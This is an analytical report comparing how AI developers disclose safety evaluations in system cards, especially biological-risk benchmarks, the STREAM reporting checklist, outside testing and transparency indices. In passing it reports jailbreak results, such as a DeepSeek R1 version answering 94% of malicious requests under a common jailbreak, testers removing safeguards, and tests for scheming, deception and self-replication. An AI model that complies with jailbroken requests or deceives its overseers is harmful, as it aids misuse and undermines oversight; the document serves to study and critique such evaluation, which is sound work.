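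The fullest exception is the version of DeepSeek's R1 paper that the journal *Nature* published in September 2025, eight months after the model's release. The January version said little about safety. DeepSeek added results from public safety benchmarks and its own set of unsafe questions, including tests in dozens of languages and under jailbreak attacks. DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, roughly level with GPT-4o's, and found that its external filter improved it. It also acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could give more workable plans for dangerous acts because it reasons better, and that further training could remove the model's protections.

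DeepSeek made these additions partly in response to the journal's reviewers. Peer review therefore led to disclosures that voluntary practice had not, but much too late to affect the release. Even the longer paper does not report biological and cyber capability tests like those Meta ran on Muse Spark.

Of the four companies, only Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments. It was not among the 12 companies whose safety frameworks METR counted in March 2025. Its technical reports arguably satisfy the Seoul wording on capabilities and limitations, but they do not show how it assessed severe risks or what result would have stopped a release.

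### Can outsiders do the testing instead?

Open weights let anyone with enough computing power examine the exact model that people are using, which can avoid disputes like the one over o1's checkpoint. Testers can also retrain the model, study its internal workings and repeat one another's results. With a closed model, they depend on the developer for access and may see only an early version.

For *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, tested a range of Chinese and American models, including on subjects that Chinese developers' reports normally omit, such as self-replication and collusion between AI agents. The institute found that no model had crossed its "red lines", but it could not rule out that most had reached the lower warning level for biology and chemistry.

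The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek models in September 2025. The most secure of them was a version of R1 that had been available for about four months. With a common jailbreak, it answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Meta has tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 too, and included its scores in the Muse Glimmer card for context. The first Muse Spark report includes most of the same tests.

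| Test | Muse Spark | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 54.4 | 58.9 |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 55.7 | 59.6 |
| Virology (VCT) | 49.7 | 48.0 |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP) | 88.4 | 89.1 |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge (WMDP) | 85.6 | 84.2 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 87.3 | 81.9 |

Kimi K3 did better on three of the six tests. These scores show that it was close enough to need a full assessment, but they do not prove that it belongs in the same "high risk" category as Muse Spark, because Meta based that rating on a wider set of tests. Meta had its own reason to publish the scores, because the strength of existing open models supports its argument that releasing Muse Glimmer adds little danger.

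Outside testing is an imperfect replacement for the developer's own, because nobody is obliged to do it and few groups have the specialists and sensitive material needed for the most informative biological tests. More importantly, it happens after release. If testers find a serious problem in a closed model, the developer can add a filter, restrict access or withdraw the model. A developer can stop offering an open-weight model for download, but existing copies remain in use.

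Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes a broader argument for openness in *The Future is for Everyone*. He calls for "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and warns against leaving superintelligence to a few institutions. This argument is compatible with testing models before release, which delays wide access by weeks or months and prevents it only if the results are bad. Wide access may also favor defenders in cybersecurity, who can use the same model as attackers to find and fix flaws. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes far longer to produce and distribute than a software patch.

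OpenAI ran such a test before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible, training one version with web browsing on tasks related to creating biological threats and another on hacking challenges. Both versions fell short of OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was below the company's "High" level for biological risk. The paper also found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models, without advancing them substantially. The method cannot anticipate every improvement that users will make later, but it tests the model in a form that an attacker could create, while the developer can still decide not to release the weights.

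## Do later cards give as much evaluation detail as earlier ones?

Most later cards give more detail, though not on every subject. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now publish much longer accounts of their safety tests than they did a few years ago. But their cards still include little about training data, and the tests change so often that new models are hard to compare with old ones. xAI's cards have also grown, but its July 2026 card lacks the human scores that helped readers interpret its biology results in April.

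### How long the cards are

| Developer | Earlier cards | Later cards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 (2024): 6 pages of assessment; Claude 4 (2025): about 120 pages | Claude Mythos Preview (2026): over 200 pages; Claude Fable 5 (2026): a reported 319 pages |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025): about 60 pages each | GPT-5.6 (2026): a reported 77 pages; GPT-6 Astra (2026): about 28,000 words |
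| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (April 2025): 6 pages | Gemini 4 Argon (2026): more than 90 pages |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 (April 2026): 8 pages | Grok 4.5 (July 2026): 28 pages |

The word count for Astra comes from Free Systems. Google split its material between two documents for Gemini 3 Pro but put it all in one for Argon, which accounts for part of its increase.

Anthropic's newest system card is not always its fullest. In August 2025, three months after the Claude 4 card, the company documented an updated model in an addendum, the *Claude 4.1 System Card*. Its last section is on page 22, and the chemical and biological tests take up about three pages. That may be enough for a small update.

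Total length is also a poor guide to how much a card contains on any one subject. The biology and chemistry tests for Claude 4 take up 16 pages (88 to 103), according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 also gives biology 16 pages, according to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Google's section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in the Argon report is 12 pages long. xAI gave these capabilities less than two pages in the Grok 4.20 card and two in the Grok 4.5 card, even though the second card is more than three times as long.

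Much of the extra length in Anthropic's cards covers topics other than dangerous capabilities. The chapter on dangerous capabilities begins on page 117 of the Claude Opus 4.5 card and on page 166 of the Opus 4.6 card, because the chapters before it, which include one on the model's welfare, grew by almost 50 pages.

Developers can also move material from the card into other documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than 60 pages to its argument about misaligned models, and counting only the cards would leave out those pages.

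### The STREAM standard

A better way to measure detail is to list what a specialist would need to know to judge a test, then check whether the developer has published it. STREAM, short for Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, is a checklist of this kind. Its first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. People from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies advised on its contents, according to Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*

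The standard has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The capability and threat that the test concerns; which results would establish or rule out a dangerous capability; an example question and answer |
| Test design | The number of questions; their format and scoring; how the test's makers wrote the grading criteria and checked their quality |
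| Test design, if people grade the answers | Who the graders were; how they graded; how far they agreed |
| Test design, if a model grades the answers | Which model it was and any changes to it; how it graded; whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other automated graders |
| Elicitation | The exact version of the model; which safeguards were on, and any changes the testers made to get around them; the techniques for drawing out the model's full ability |
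| Performance | Representative scores, such as an average or a maximum; the uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Comparison, with a human baseline | Who took the test and how the testers recruited them; their scores, and how their test differed from the model's; what the testers did to get their best performance |
| Comparison, without a human baseline | Why a human baseline would be unsuitable or impractical; some other point of comparison |
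| Interpretation | The overall conclusion and the evidence for it; what results would have disproved it, and whether the developer set these in advance; predictions about performance in the near future; the time allowed for studying the results before release; notable disagreements |

Some of the criteria are alternatives, so no test has to meet more than 23 of them. The interpretation criteria apply once to the whole document, and the others apply to each test. Each criterion has minimum requirements for partial credit and a longer list for full credit. A developer can withhold dangerous details and still get credit if an outside party vouches for them, which addresses the usual objection that transparency about biological weapons would help attackers.

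The hardest requirement to meet is probably that developers say what would have disproved their conclusion. Readers learn little from "we found no serious risk" if no plausible score would have changed the developer's mind. Mowshowitz's complaint about the biological threshold in the Mythos 5.2 card was essentially that Anthropic had not met this requirement.

The time allowed for studying the results also matters. If testers deliver a surprising score the day before launch, the developer has little chance to investigate it, however careful the test was.

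### What the October 2025 study found

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from the spring of 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Gemini they used a document dated June 27, not the six pages Google published in April. They deliberately chose companies that were already among the most open about this kind of testing. Some other developers had published too little for a useful comparison, or nothing at all.

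For most tests, two researchers independently rated each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, voting in a few cases. They sent the ratings to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more of the three reports, and eight were met fully by at least one. No developer met as many as 16 on any single test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria on a test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 on a set of long questions about biological threats. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

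None of the reports met any of the remaining seven criteria. No developer included an example question, fully described its elicitation, or stated concretely what would have disproved its conclusions about the model's capabilities.

Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six chemical and biological benchmarks with those of earlier Gemini models, without giving human experts' scores. Readers could see that the new model did somewhat better than the old ones, but not whether any of them were good enough to be worrying. Reed and colleagues looked up expert scores on the same tests and added them to Google's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

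That result is much more striking than a modest improvement on the previous model, and the information was already public. The researchers disclosed one flaw in the comparison. The experts took a harder version of the Virology Capabilities Test than the model did, so the chart probably exaggerates Gemini's lead on that test.

The same virology test caused a different problem in the o3 report. It covers troubleshooting in virology laboratories, and OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at this work. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later ran both models on the version it recommends, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published that recommendation after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed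 it. But OpenAI could have warned that the easier format might hide a difference between the models, and it did clearly explain its changes to another test.

In the Claude report, Anthropic described the subject of a private benchmark of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the questions required facts or detailed planning. One example, with sensitive parts removed, would have settled this, and the other 32 questions could have stayed secret.

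The study covers only benchmarks, so it assesses some developers' testing more completely than others'. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks made up around 80% of Google DeepMind's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. Reed and colleagues therefore probably examined most of Google's testing but less than half of Anthropic's.

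Human uplift trials, which test whether access to a model helps people, provide some of the best evidence, but developers get no credit under STREAM for reporting them, however well they do so. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers' flagship models in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic had reported such a trial. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

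McCaslin had also led the work on the standard, so the study partly tested how useful her own checklist was. Companies had a chance to object, which reduces that concern. A more important limit is that the study covers only one season. STREAM came out after all three reports, so the results cannot show whether anyone has used it since.

### Biological risk in six cards

The table compares one subject across six models to give a rough picture of what changed. "Unconfirmed" does not mean that the developer left the detail out.

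| Model | Tests | Human baseline | Version tested | Elicitation | Outside testers | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Questions from experts, with no benchmark score | None, but a comparison with search engines | Early version with few safeguards | Experts' own prompts, and chemistry tools in one case | Individual experts | Could save time finding obscure information, but could not design new substances |
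| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | 6 benchmarks | None | March version, in the May card | Not fully described | No results on these risks | Below the alert threshold |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 6 benchmarks | On all 6 | Final version | Safeguards off, single agent | Unnamed, for refusals, on an early version | Similar to Grok 4 and other frontier models |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 6 benchmarks | None | Final version | Safeguards off, high reasoning, tools for one test | None reported | "Sub-threshold" knowledge |
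| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | A set of evaluations, with results close to Mythos 5.1's | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed for biology | Past the first threshold, below the second |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Assessments against two sets of thresholds, plus static tests | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | A general section for all risks | A section for these risks | Unconfirmed |

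GPT-4's card reports the least measurement, but its comparison with search engines addressed how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do. Many later benchmarks, such as knowledge tests, do not measure this.

OpenAI later ran a proper trial but published it outside the system card. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reports that the gains from GPT-4 were too small to be statistically significant. OpenAI also pointed out that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat, and that the trial did not cover physical construction.

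xAI's two cards are the easiest to compare directly, because both give all their scores in a few short tables.

| Test | Human baseline | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP) | 61% | 91% | 90.9% |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge (WMDP) | 43% | 90% | 87.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22% | 54% | 65.5% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 79% | 79% | 87.0%, on an open-ended version |
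| Scientific figures (FigQA) | 77% | 66% | Not reported |
| Cloning problems (CloningScenarios) | 60% | 67% | Not reported separately |
| Practical laboratory skills (LAB-Bench) | – | – | 71.1% |
| Computational biology (BixBench) | – | – | 93.8% |

The human column comes from the Grok 4.20 card, in which xAI reported human baselines, as Google had not done for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model did far better than people on virology and worse at reading scientific figures. xAI warned that the baselines probably understate how well experts would do on questions in their exact field.

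However, Grok's 54% on the virology test may not be fairly comparable with the human score of 22%, because xAI calls the test only "multiple-choice" and does not specify which version Grok took. The human score matches the difficulty that Reed and colleagues describe for the harder version, but Grok may have taken the easier one.

xAI also misread its own table. In the text, it wrote that Grok 4.20 did worse than the human baseline on CloningScenarios, while the table has the model ahead by 67% to 60%. It credited most of the improvement over Grok 4 to FigQA, where the score rose from 29% to 66%, and did not mention that CloningScenarios had risen from 45% to 67%. Only readers who had the individual scores could notice this.

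For Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI dropped the human baseline and merged several practical skills into one LAB-Bench score. Someone reading only the July card would not know that the virology score had risen by more than 11 points, to about three times the human figure in the April card. SpaceXAI concluded that the model would give "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". That may be right, but six benchmark scores are weak evidence for it, particularly as SpaceXAI did not say what score would have crossed the threshold.

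Neither card would score well under STREAM. For the biology tests, xAI did not report the number of questions, the number of runs or a margin of error, and it gave no example question. It did state the model version and whether safeguards were on, but it gave conflicting accounts of the safeguards for Grok 4.5.

Anthropic explained its conclusion about Opus 5.5 in the executive summary, saying that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the second threshold. Those weaknesses limit how well the model could stand in for scarce human experts. This explanation is more informative than just stating "sub-threshold", but readers have to open the Mythos 5.1 card to find out what the weaknesses were.

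Anthropic had reasoned in the same way in July, when it judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. Both conclusions depend on a stronger model that the company was unsure about. In its June card, which *Claude Fable 5* reproduces, Anthropic described the decision that Mythos 5 fell below the second threshold as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic again reported "some uncertainty" about Mythos 5.1. Between June and September, it had updated the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which it listed as a change in the August Risk Report. A biologist would need that report and at least two cards to follow the reasoning about Opus 5.5 fully.

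In the Argon report, Google spends about five pages on whether the model reached the critical capability level for these risks. It spends about one page, under the heading "additional", on static evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions. Such benchmarks were most of what Google reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google also describes the threats it had in mind, but it covers elicitation for these risks in a general section, while cybersecurity and manipulation each have their own elicitation sections.

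### What has grown and what has shrunk

Trials with people have grown most clearly at Anthropic. The Opus 4.5 card has one section on such a trial in biology, and the Opus 4.6 card has two. For Mythos Preview, *Section 2*, an online digest of the card's chapter on dangerous capabilities, reports a virology trial. People working without the model averaged a score of 0.27, compared with 0.68 for the best group using Mythos Preview. Mythos users averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for users of Claude Opus 4.6.

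Such trials are hard for outsiders to check because they need specialists, recruits and weeks of work, whereas anyone with access to a model can rerun a public benchmark in an afternoon. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that Anthropic's decision depended mostly on tests involving people. Red teamers had found that the model lacked strategic judgment, did not produce expert-level ideas and gave poorly calibrated technical advice. The reviewers knew of no new automated test for the second threshold since May 2026, when Anthropic introduced a task on designing RNA sequences in the card for Claude Opus 4.8.

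Developers have good reason to rely less on the old automated tests. Many are close to saturated, meaning that models score so near the maximum that the tests can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. In the Mythos Preview card, scores on the long virology tasks ranged from 0.79 to a perfect 1.00. Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 had almost identical scores on hazardous biology knowledge, but quite different scores on virology.

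Dropping a saturated test is sensible, but it breaks the series of comparable results. A developer could avoid this by running the old and new tests on the same model before retiring the old one. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 card gave the long virology tasks and the Virology Capabilities Test their own sections. The Mythos Preview card kept both tests but put their results in one figure, which seems a reasonable way to save space on tests that matter less.

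OpenAI has been adding tests. Turner, who had not seen some of the evaluations in the GPT-6.2 card before, describes three of them:

- Bio-Probe asks the model to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.
- EUREKA-Bench asks the model to invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. It grades accuracy and novelty separately.
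- An evaluation by Sequitur Research measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can do alone, using harmless organisms.

OpenAI described the three tests more fully than anything in the biology part of the GPT-4 card. It called all of them exploratory, so they probably had less influence on its overall judgment. Bio-Probe had only 21 results, so a few lucky guesses could change its score noticeably.

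Over the long run, detail about training data has shrunk the most. No recent card from these four developers has anything like the percentages by source that Meta published for the first LLaMA model in February 2023. Disclosure has improved slightly since 2025. Google gave more detail for Gemini 3 Pro than for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI disclosed that it had used anonymized data from people working in Cursor, a coding tool, and gave a training cutoff of January 2026. The Grok 4.20 card's three sentences on training included neither detail. But the rest of the Grok 4.5 description, such as "publicly available data", could apply to almost any language model.

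Anthropic's reporting on outside testing has improved. The Opus 5.5 card includes a summary of an evaluation by METR (2026), which tested whether the model could greatly speed up AI research. METR had access for ten business days, used five tasks and was not paid. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR added that it had not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. The summary gives far more detail than xAI's mention of unnamed evaluators, and it lets readers judge how independent the work was.

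Outside testers can also publish details that help with the checkpoint problem. In a report on one unreleased model, SecureBio said it had tested the more recent of two checkpoints, with the reasoning setting at "xhigh", on four sets of fixed questions. The model set a new record on the Virology Capabilities Test. Developers would come closer to meeting STREAM's elicitation criteria if they included the same details about versions and settings in their own cards.

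xAI, like its larger rivals, has given more detail on its safeguards over time. In April, it wrote that its filter refused "almost all" direct requests for restricted biological and chemical knowledge. In July, it gave separate figures of 97.9% for biology, 96.7% for chemistry and 97.9% for radiological and nuclear questions.

But figures like these describe safeguards at launch, which developers can adjust at any time. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests of refusals with 542 biology prompts, sorted by how dangerous the subject is. Between October 6 and November 5, 2026, most models from ten developers barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%. A biologist who gave up on the model in October after reading its card might have found it useful in November. A card published on release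 day can't include such changes, but developers could add later results to the online version.

The answer therefore depends on both the developer and the kind of detail.

| Developer | Evidence on biological risk | Test methods | Training data | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More, especially trials with people | More on trials, less space for old benchmarks | Little change | More, with terms for METR's work |
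| OpenAI | Much more than for GPT-4 | More, with many new tests | Far less than Meta gave for LLaMA | Still present, now including simulated laboratory work |
| Google | Much more since April 2025 | More on threats and thresholds | Slightly more | More, with a section for each area of misuse |
| xAI | Same number of tests, without human scores | Less, because it merged some scores | Slightly more | None for Grok 4.5, then some for Grok 4.6 |

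xAI is the only one of the four whose biology evidence became less informative between its spring and summer cards in 2026, and it could reverse most of the loss by restoring one column of numbers.

### Why the cards are hard to compare

More detail from each developer has not made it easy to choose between models or judge which is safer. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, describe Free Systems' attempt to reduce the evidence to trading cards. The 22 model and system cards collected for it total about 476,000 words, which would take nearly 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest. OpenAI's longest card, for Astra, was below that average.

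Campsie and colleagues found that the documents differed in focus as well as length. Some were mostly about performance, while others gave more space to safety or to the decision to release. The number of quantitative tests ranged from a handful to dozens. Even when two developers reported the same benchmark, they might have used different subsets of the questions, different tools or different amounts of reasoning. Saturation made comparison harder still, because a small gap between two scores near the maximum is difficult to interpret.

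Some important properties, such as alignment, also have no common scale. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model", but that claim is harder to compare with another company's results than a mathematics score is.

Campsie and colleagues do not blame developers for writing their own tests, since the old ones may no longer capture the risks that matter. That reasoning is fair, but it does not justify differences that serve no purpose. Two companies can each write a new biology test and still both run the recommended version of the Virology Capabilities Test and report the human score beside their results. A short set of shared results, reported under the same conditions, would add a page or two to documents that already run to hundreds of pages.

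There is so much material that even people who set out to read it all can make mistakes. Campsie and colleagues, for example, wrote that Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with an extensive card, although SpaceXAI had published 28 pages on Grok 4.5 a month earlier.

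## Why do outside scores of disclosure disagree?

Outside groups have scored this material, and their results for xAI differ widely. In December 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave the company 14 points out of 100, the joint lowest score in a recurring index from Stanford University. The same month, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) put xAI among the leaders at about 80%. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave it an F.

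The three groups measured different things and looked at different versions of Grok. Mamirov and colleagues mainly recorded whether public information existed on each topic, while reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) judged whether xAI's safety work was good enough. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined the narrower question of whether published test results came with the settings needed to repeat them.

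| Measure | Method | Result for xAI | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford index, December 2025 | Researchers score 100 indicators | 14 out of 100, for Grok 3 | How much does a company disclose about building, selling and supervising its model? |
| Atlas, December 2025 | Language models rate what a web search finds | About 80%, for several Grok models | Can a reader find public information on each standard topic? |
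| FLI index, July 2026 | Seven experts grade evidence that FLI collected | D- for risk assessment and F overall, using Grok 4.1 | Do these experts consider a company's safety practices adequate? |
| Evaluation Cards, June 2026 | Software looks for missing test settings | No company score | Could somebody else repeat a published test? |

### Stanford's index

The Stanford index covers much more than safety. Of its 100 indicators, 34 concern what goes into a model (such as data, labor and computing power); 30 concern the model itself; and 36 concern its distribution and use. A company can earn points by disclosing how much water it used in training, how it pays the people who write its training data, or which businesses are its largest users. Only ten of the 100 indicators are in the two groups on a model's risks and the measures against them. A developer could therefore publish an excellent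 system card and still get a low score.

Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of those submitted reports on their flagship models, and the Stanford team wrote reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history. DeepSeek got 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18, and Midjourney and xAI each got 14. IBM's score shows that it was unusually open about how it built and sells its Granite 3.3 model, but it isn't evidence that IBM tested Granite for biological risks more thoroughly than Anthropic tested Claude.

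The average score on the *Foundation Model Transparency Index* was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues describe the 2025 drop as a decline in transparency, but the method changed each time. The 2023 edition scored ten companies on information that was already public. In 2024, the team asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. These disclosures account for much of the rise that Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues found that year.

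Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rewrote its indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. It also added four companies, all of which scored below average. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. Only 30% of the companies contacted submitted reports, down from 74% in 2024, and companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher.

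Part of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Harder indicators probably don't explain drops that large, since Amazon lost only two points. Mistral had also stopped submitting a report, but so had Anthropic, which lost only five points. The index is better for comparing companies within one year than for measuring how much the industry has changed.

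### How the Atlas reached 80%

Mamirov and colleagues wanted a score that did not depend on companies' cooperation. Their software searches the web for information on each topic in a list, and three language models then classify the topic, by majority vote, as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3, whereas the Stanford index took a team a year.

The list has eight sections with different weights. The table shows the percentages for four models on the project's live dashboard, also called *AI Transparency Atlas*. The totals in the last row come from applying the published weights to those percentages.

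| Section | Weight | Grok 3 | Grok 4 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25 | 64% | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| Critical risk | 20 | 100% | 90% | 80% | 45% |
| Model details | 15 | 90% | 90% | 93% | 100% |
| Training data | 15 | 60% | 100% | 87% | 87% |
| Intended use | 10 | 50% | 100% | 70% | 50% |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
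| Risk mitigations | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Total | 100 | 75.5 | 93.5 | 87 | 68 |

xAI scored high partly because of how the categories are weighted. Safety evaluation and "critical risk" (weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, child safety and privacy) make up 45% of the total, and xAI's early cards were almost entirely about safety. Those cards left out most of what the Stanford team counts, such as energy use and the treatment of data workers.

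The scoring rule probably matters more. According to the dashboard, each topic gets full points if any information is present and none otherwise, so one sentence about cyberattacks would earn the same five points as a chapter. Mamirov and colleagues argue in their paper that superficial statements score lower than detailed ones, which fits the paper's three labels but not the dashboard's rule. They also judged that GPT-5's card had the most extensive safety evaluation sections of the five frontier cards they reviewed. Yet GPT-5 and Grok 4 both score 100% for safety evaluation on the dashboard, because extra detail on a topic earns no more points.

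Some of the dashboard's results are hard to believe. Grok 3 has full marks for critical risk, although xAI released it without a card. Gemini 2.5 Pro has 45%, although Google published results for several dangerous capabilities. Grok 3's score may be high because the search picked up articles by outsiders or documents about later Grok models. Mamirov and colleagues do not report comparing the scores with human readers' ratings, which might have caught such errors.

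The paper also has smaller problems. It describes a framework of 23 subsections, but its table lists 36. Reporting red-teaming results earns one point, the same as naming the model's developer. The paper acknowledges that companies could write their cards to maximize the score.

The method is still useful for finding topics that many developers skip. The 50 models lost a total of 148 points for missing information on deceptive behavior. The topic is worth four points, so under the dashboard's all-or-nothing rule, 37 models had nothing on it. By the same calculation, 31 had nothing on hallucinations and 29 had nothing on child safety evaluations. A regulator could use a quick search like this to decide which cards to read first, but someone would still need to read them.

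### How FLI graded the same kind of evidence

FLI's staff collected evidence on nine companies until June 3, 2026, from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. They organized it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in each domain, though not every expert graded every domain. FLI averaged the grades within each domain and then across all six.

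Risk assessment is the domain closest to what a system card contains. Its six indicators cover dangerous capability evaluations, elicitation, trials with people, independent review of the developer's tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws.

| Company | Model | Risk assessment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | C+ | C+ (2.28) |
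| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | C+ | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Muse Spark | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | F | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Max | F | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | D- | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | V4 | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | F | F (0.33) |

The overall grade for OpenAI comes from the text of the report, since the summary table gives it a C for the same score.

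xAI's F is its overall grade, and much of it has little to do with disclosure. The company also got an F for governance, for its approach to existential risk and for current harms, where one criticism was that people had used Grok to create sexualized images of minors. Even a C+ for risk assessment would have raised its overall score only to about 0.92, a D-. Z.ai and Alibaba finished above xAI overall despite doing worse on risk assessment. The D- is therefore the fairer grade to compare with the Atlas's 80%.

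FLI's evidence tables, especially the entries for OpenAI and xAI, show how those two results can both follow from the same kind of document. For each of five types of dangerous capability, the tables list what the developer had tested.

| Risk | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | xAI, Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Seven internal tests, outside testing and a reward program for jailbreaks | Tests of knowledge and laboratory skills, with human baselines |
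| Cyberattacks | Hacking challenges, 15 simulated networks, attacks on widely used software and three outside testing organizations | One knowledge test and one set of hacking challenges |
| Automated AI research | Four tests, one of which used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research | Not mentioned |
| Scheming and misalignment | Tests of deception, internal coding work and written reasoning, plus outside testing | One honesty test and one sycophancy test |
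| Manipulation | Not mentioned | The same honesty and sycophancy tests |

OpenAI and xAI each covered four of the five subjects, so a simple count would give them the same score. Meta would also get four, while Anthropic and Google would get five. But anyone who reads what the companies did would rank OpenAI well above xAI. A sycophancy test, for example, is weak evidence about whether a model could manipulate its users. The FLI panel could take such differences into account, and one member said xAI's assessment had "gaping holes", including weak elicitation and a lack of tests on AI research.

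The only elicitation step FLI recorded for xAI was that the company had removed the safeguards from the versions it tested. OpenAI and Anthropic had also given their models tools and more computing time or repeated attempts.

Scores based on counting disclosures agree more closely with scores based on judgment when a company publishes almost nothing. FLI found no relevant dangerous capability evaluations from Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba, and gave all three an F for risk assessment. On the Atlas dashboard, Alibaba's older Qwen3-Max scores only 16% for safety evaluation, though it scores higher for critical risk, at 55%.

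The leading companies got no grade above C+, partly because the panel used an absolute standard. FLI found no independent review of any of the nine companies' own safety evaluations, and no trial with human participants for any of the flagship models it had chosen.

### How much should readers trust the FLI grades?

FLI advocates stronger controls on AI, so it is not a neutral grader. Its report urges companies to honor earlier promises to pause development if risks become too great. Its indicators include whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and whether the company answered FLI's survey. Both indicators belong to the information-sharing domain, so they can lower a company's overall grade but should not affect risk assessment.

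Using outside reviewers reduces this problem, but FLI chose the panel and prepared the evidence it read. The panel includes respected researchers such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, as well as Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. Reviewers less worried about AI might have given every company higher grades. I expect the order would change less, because the difference between OpenAI's tests and Mistral's is easy to see.

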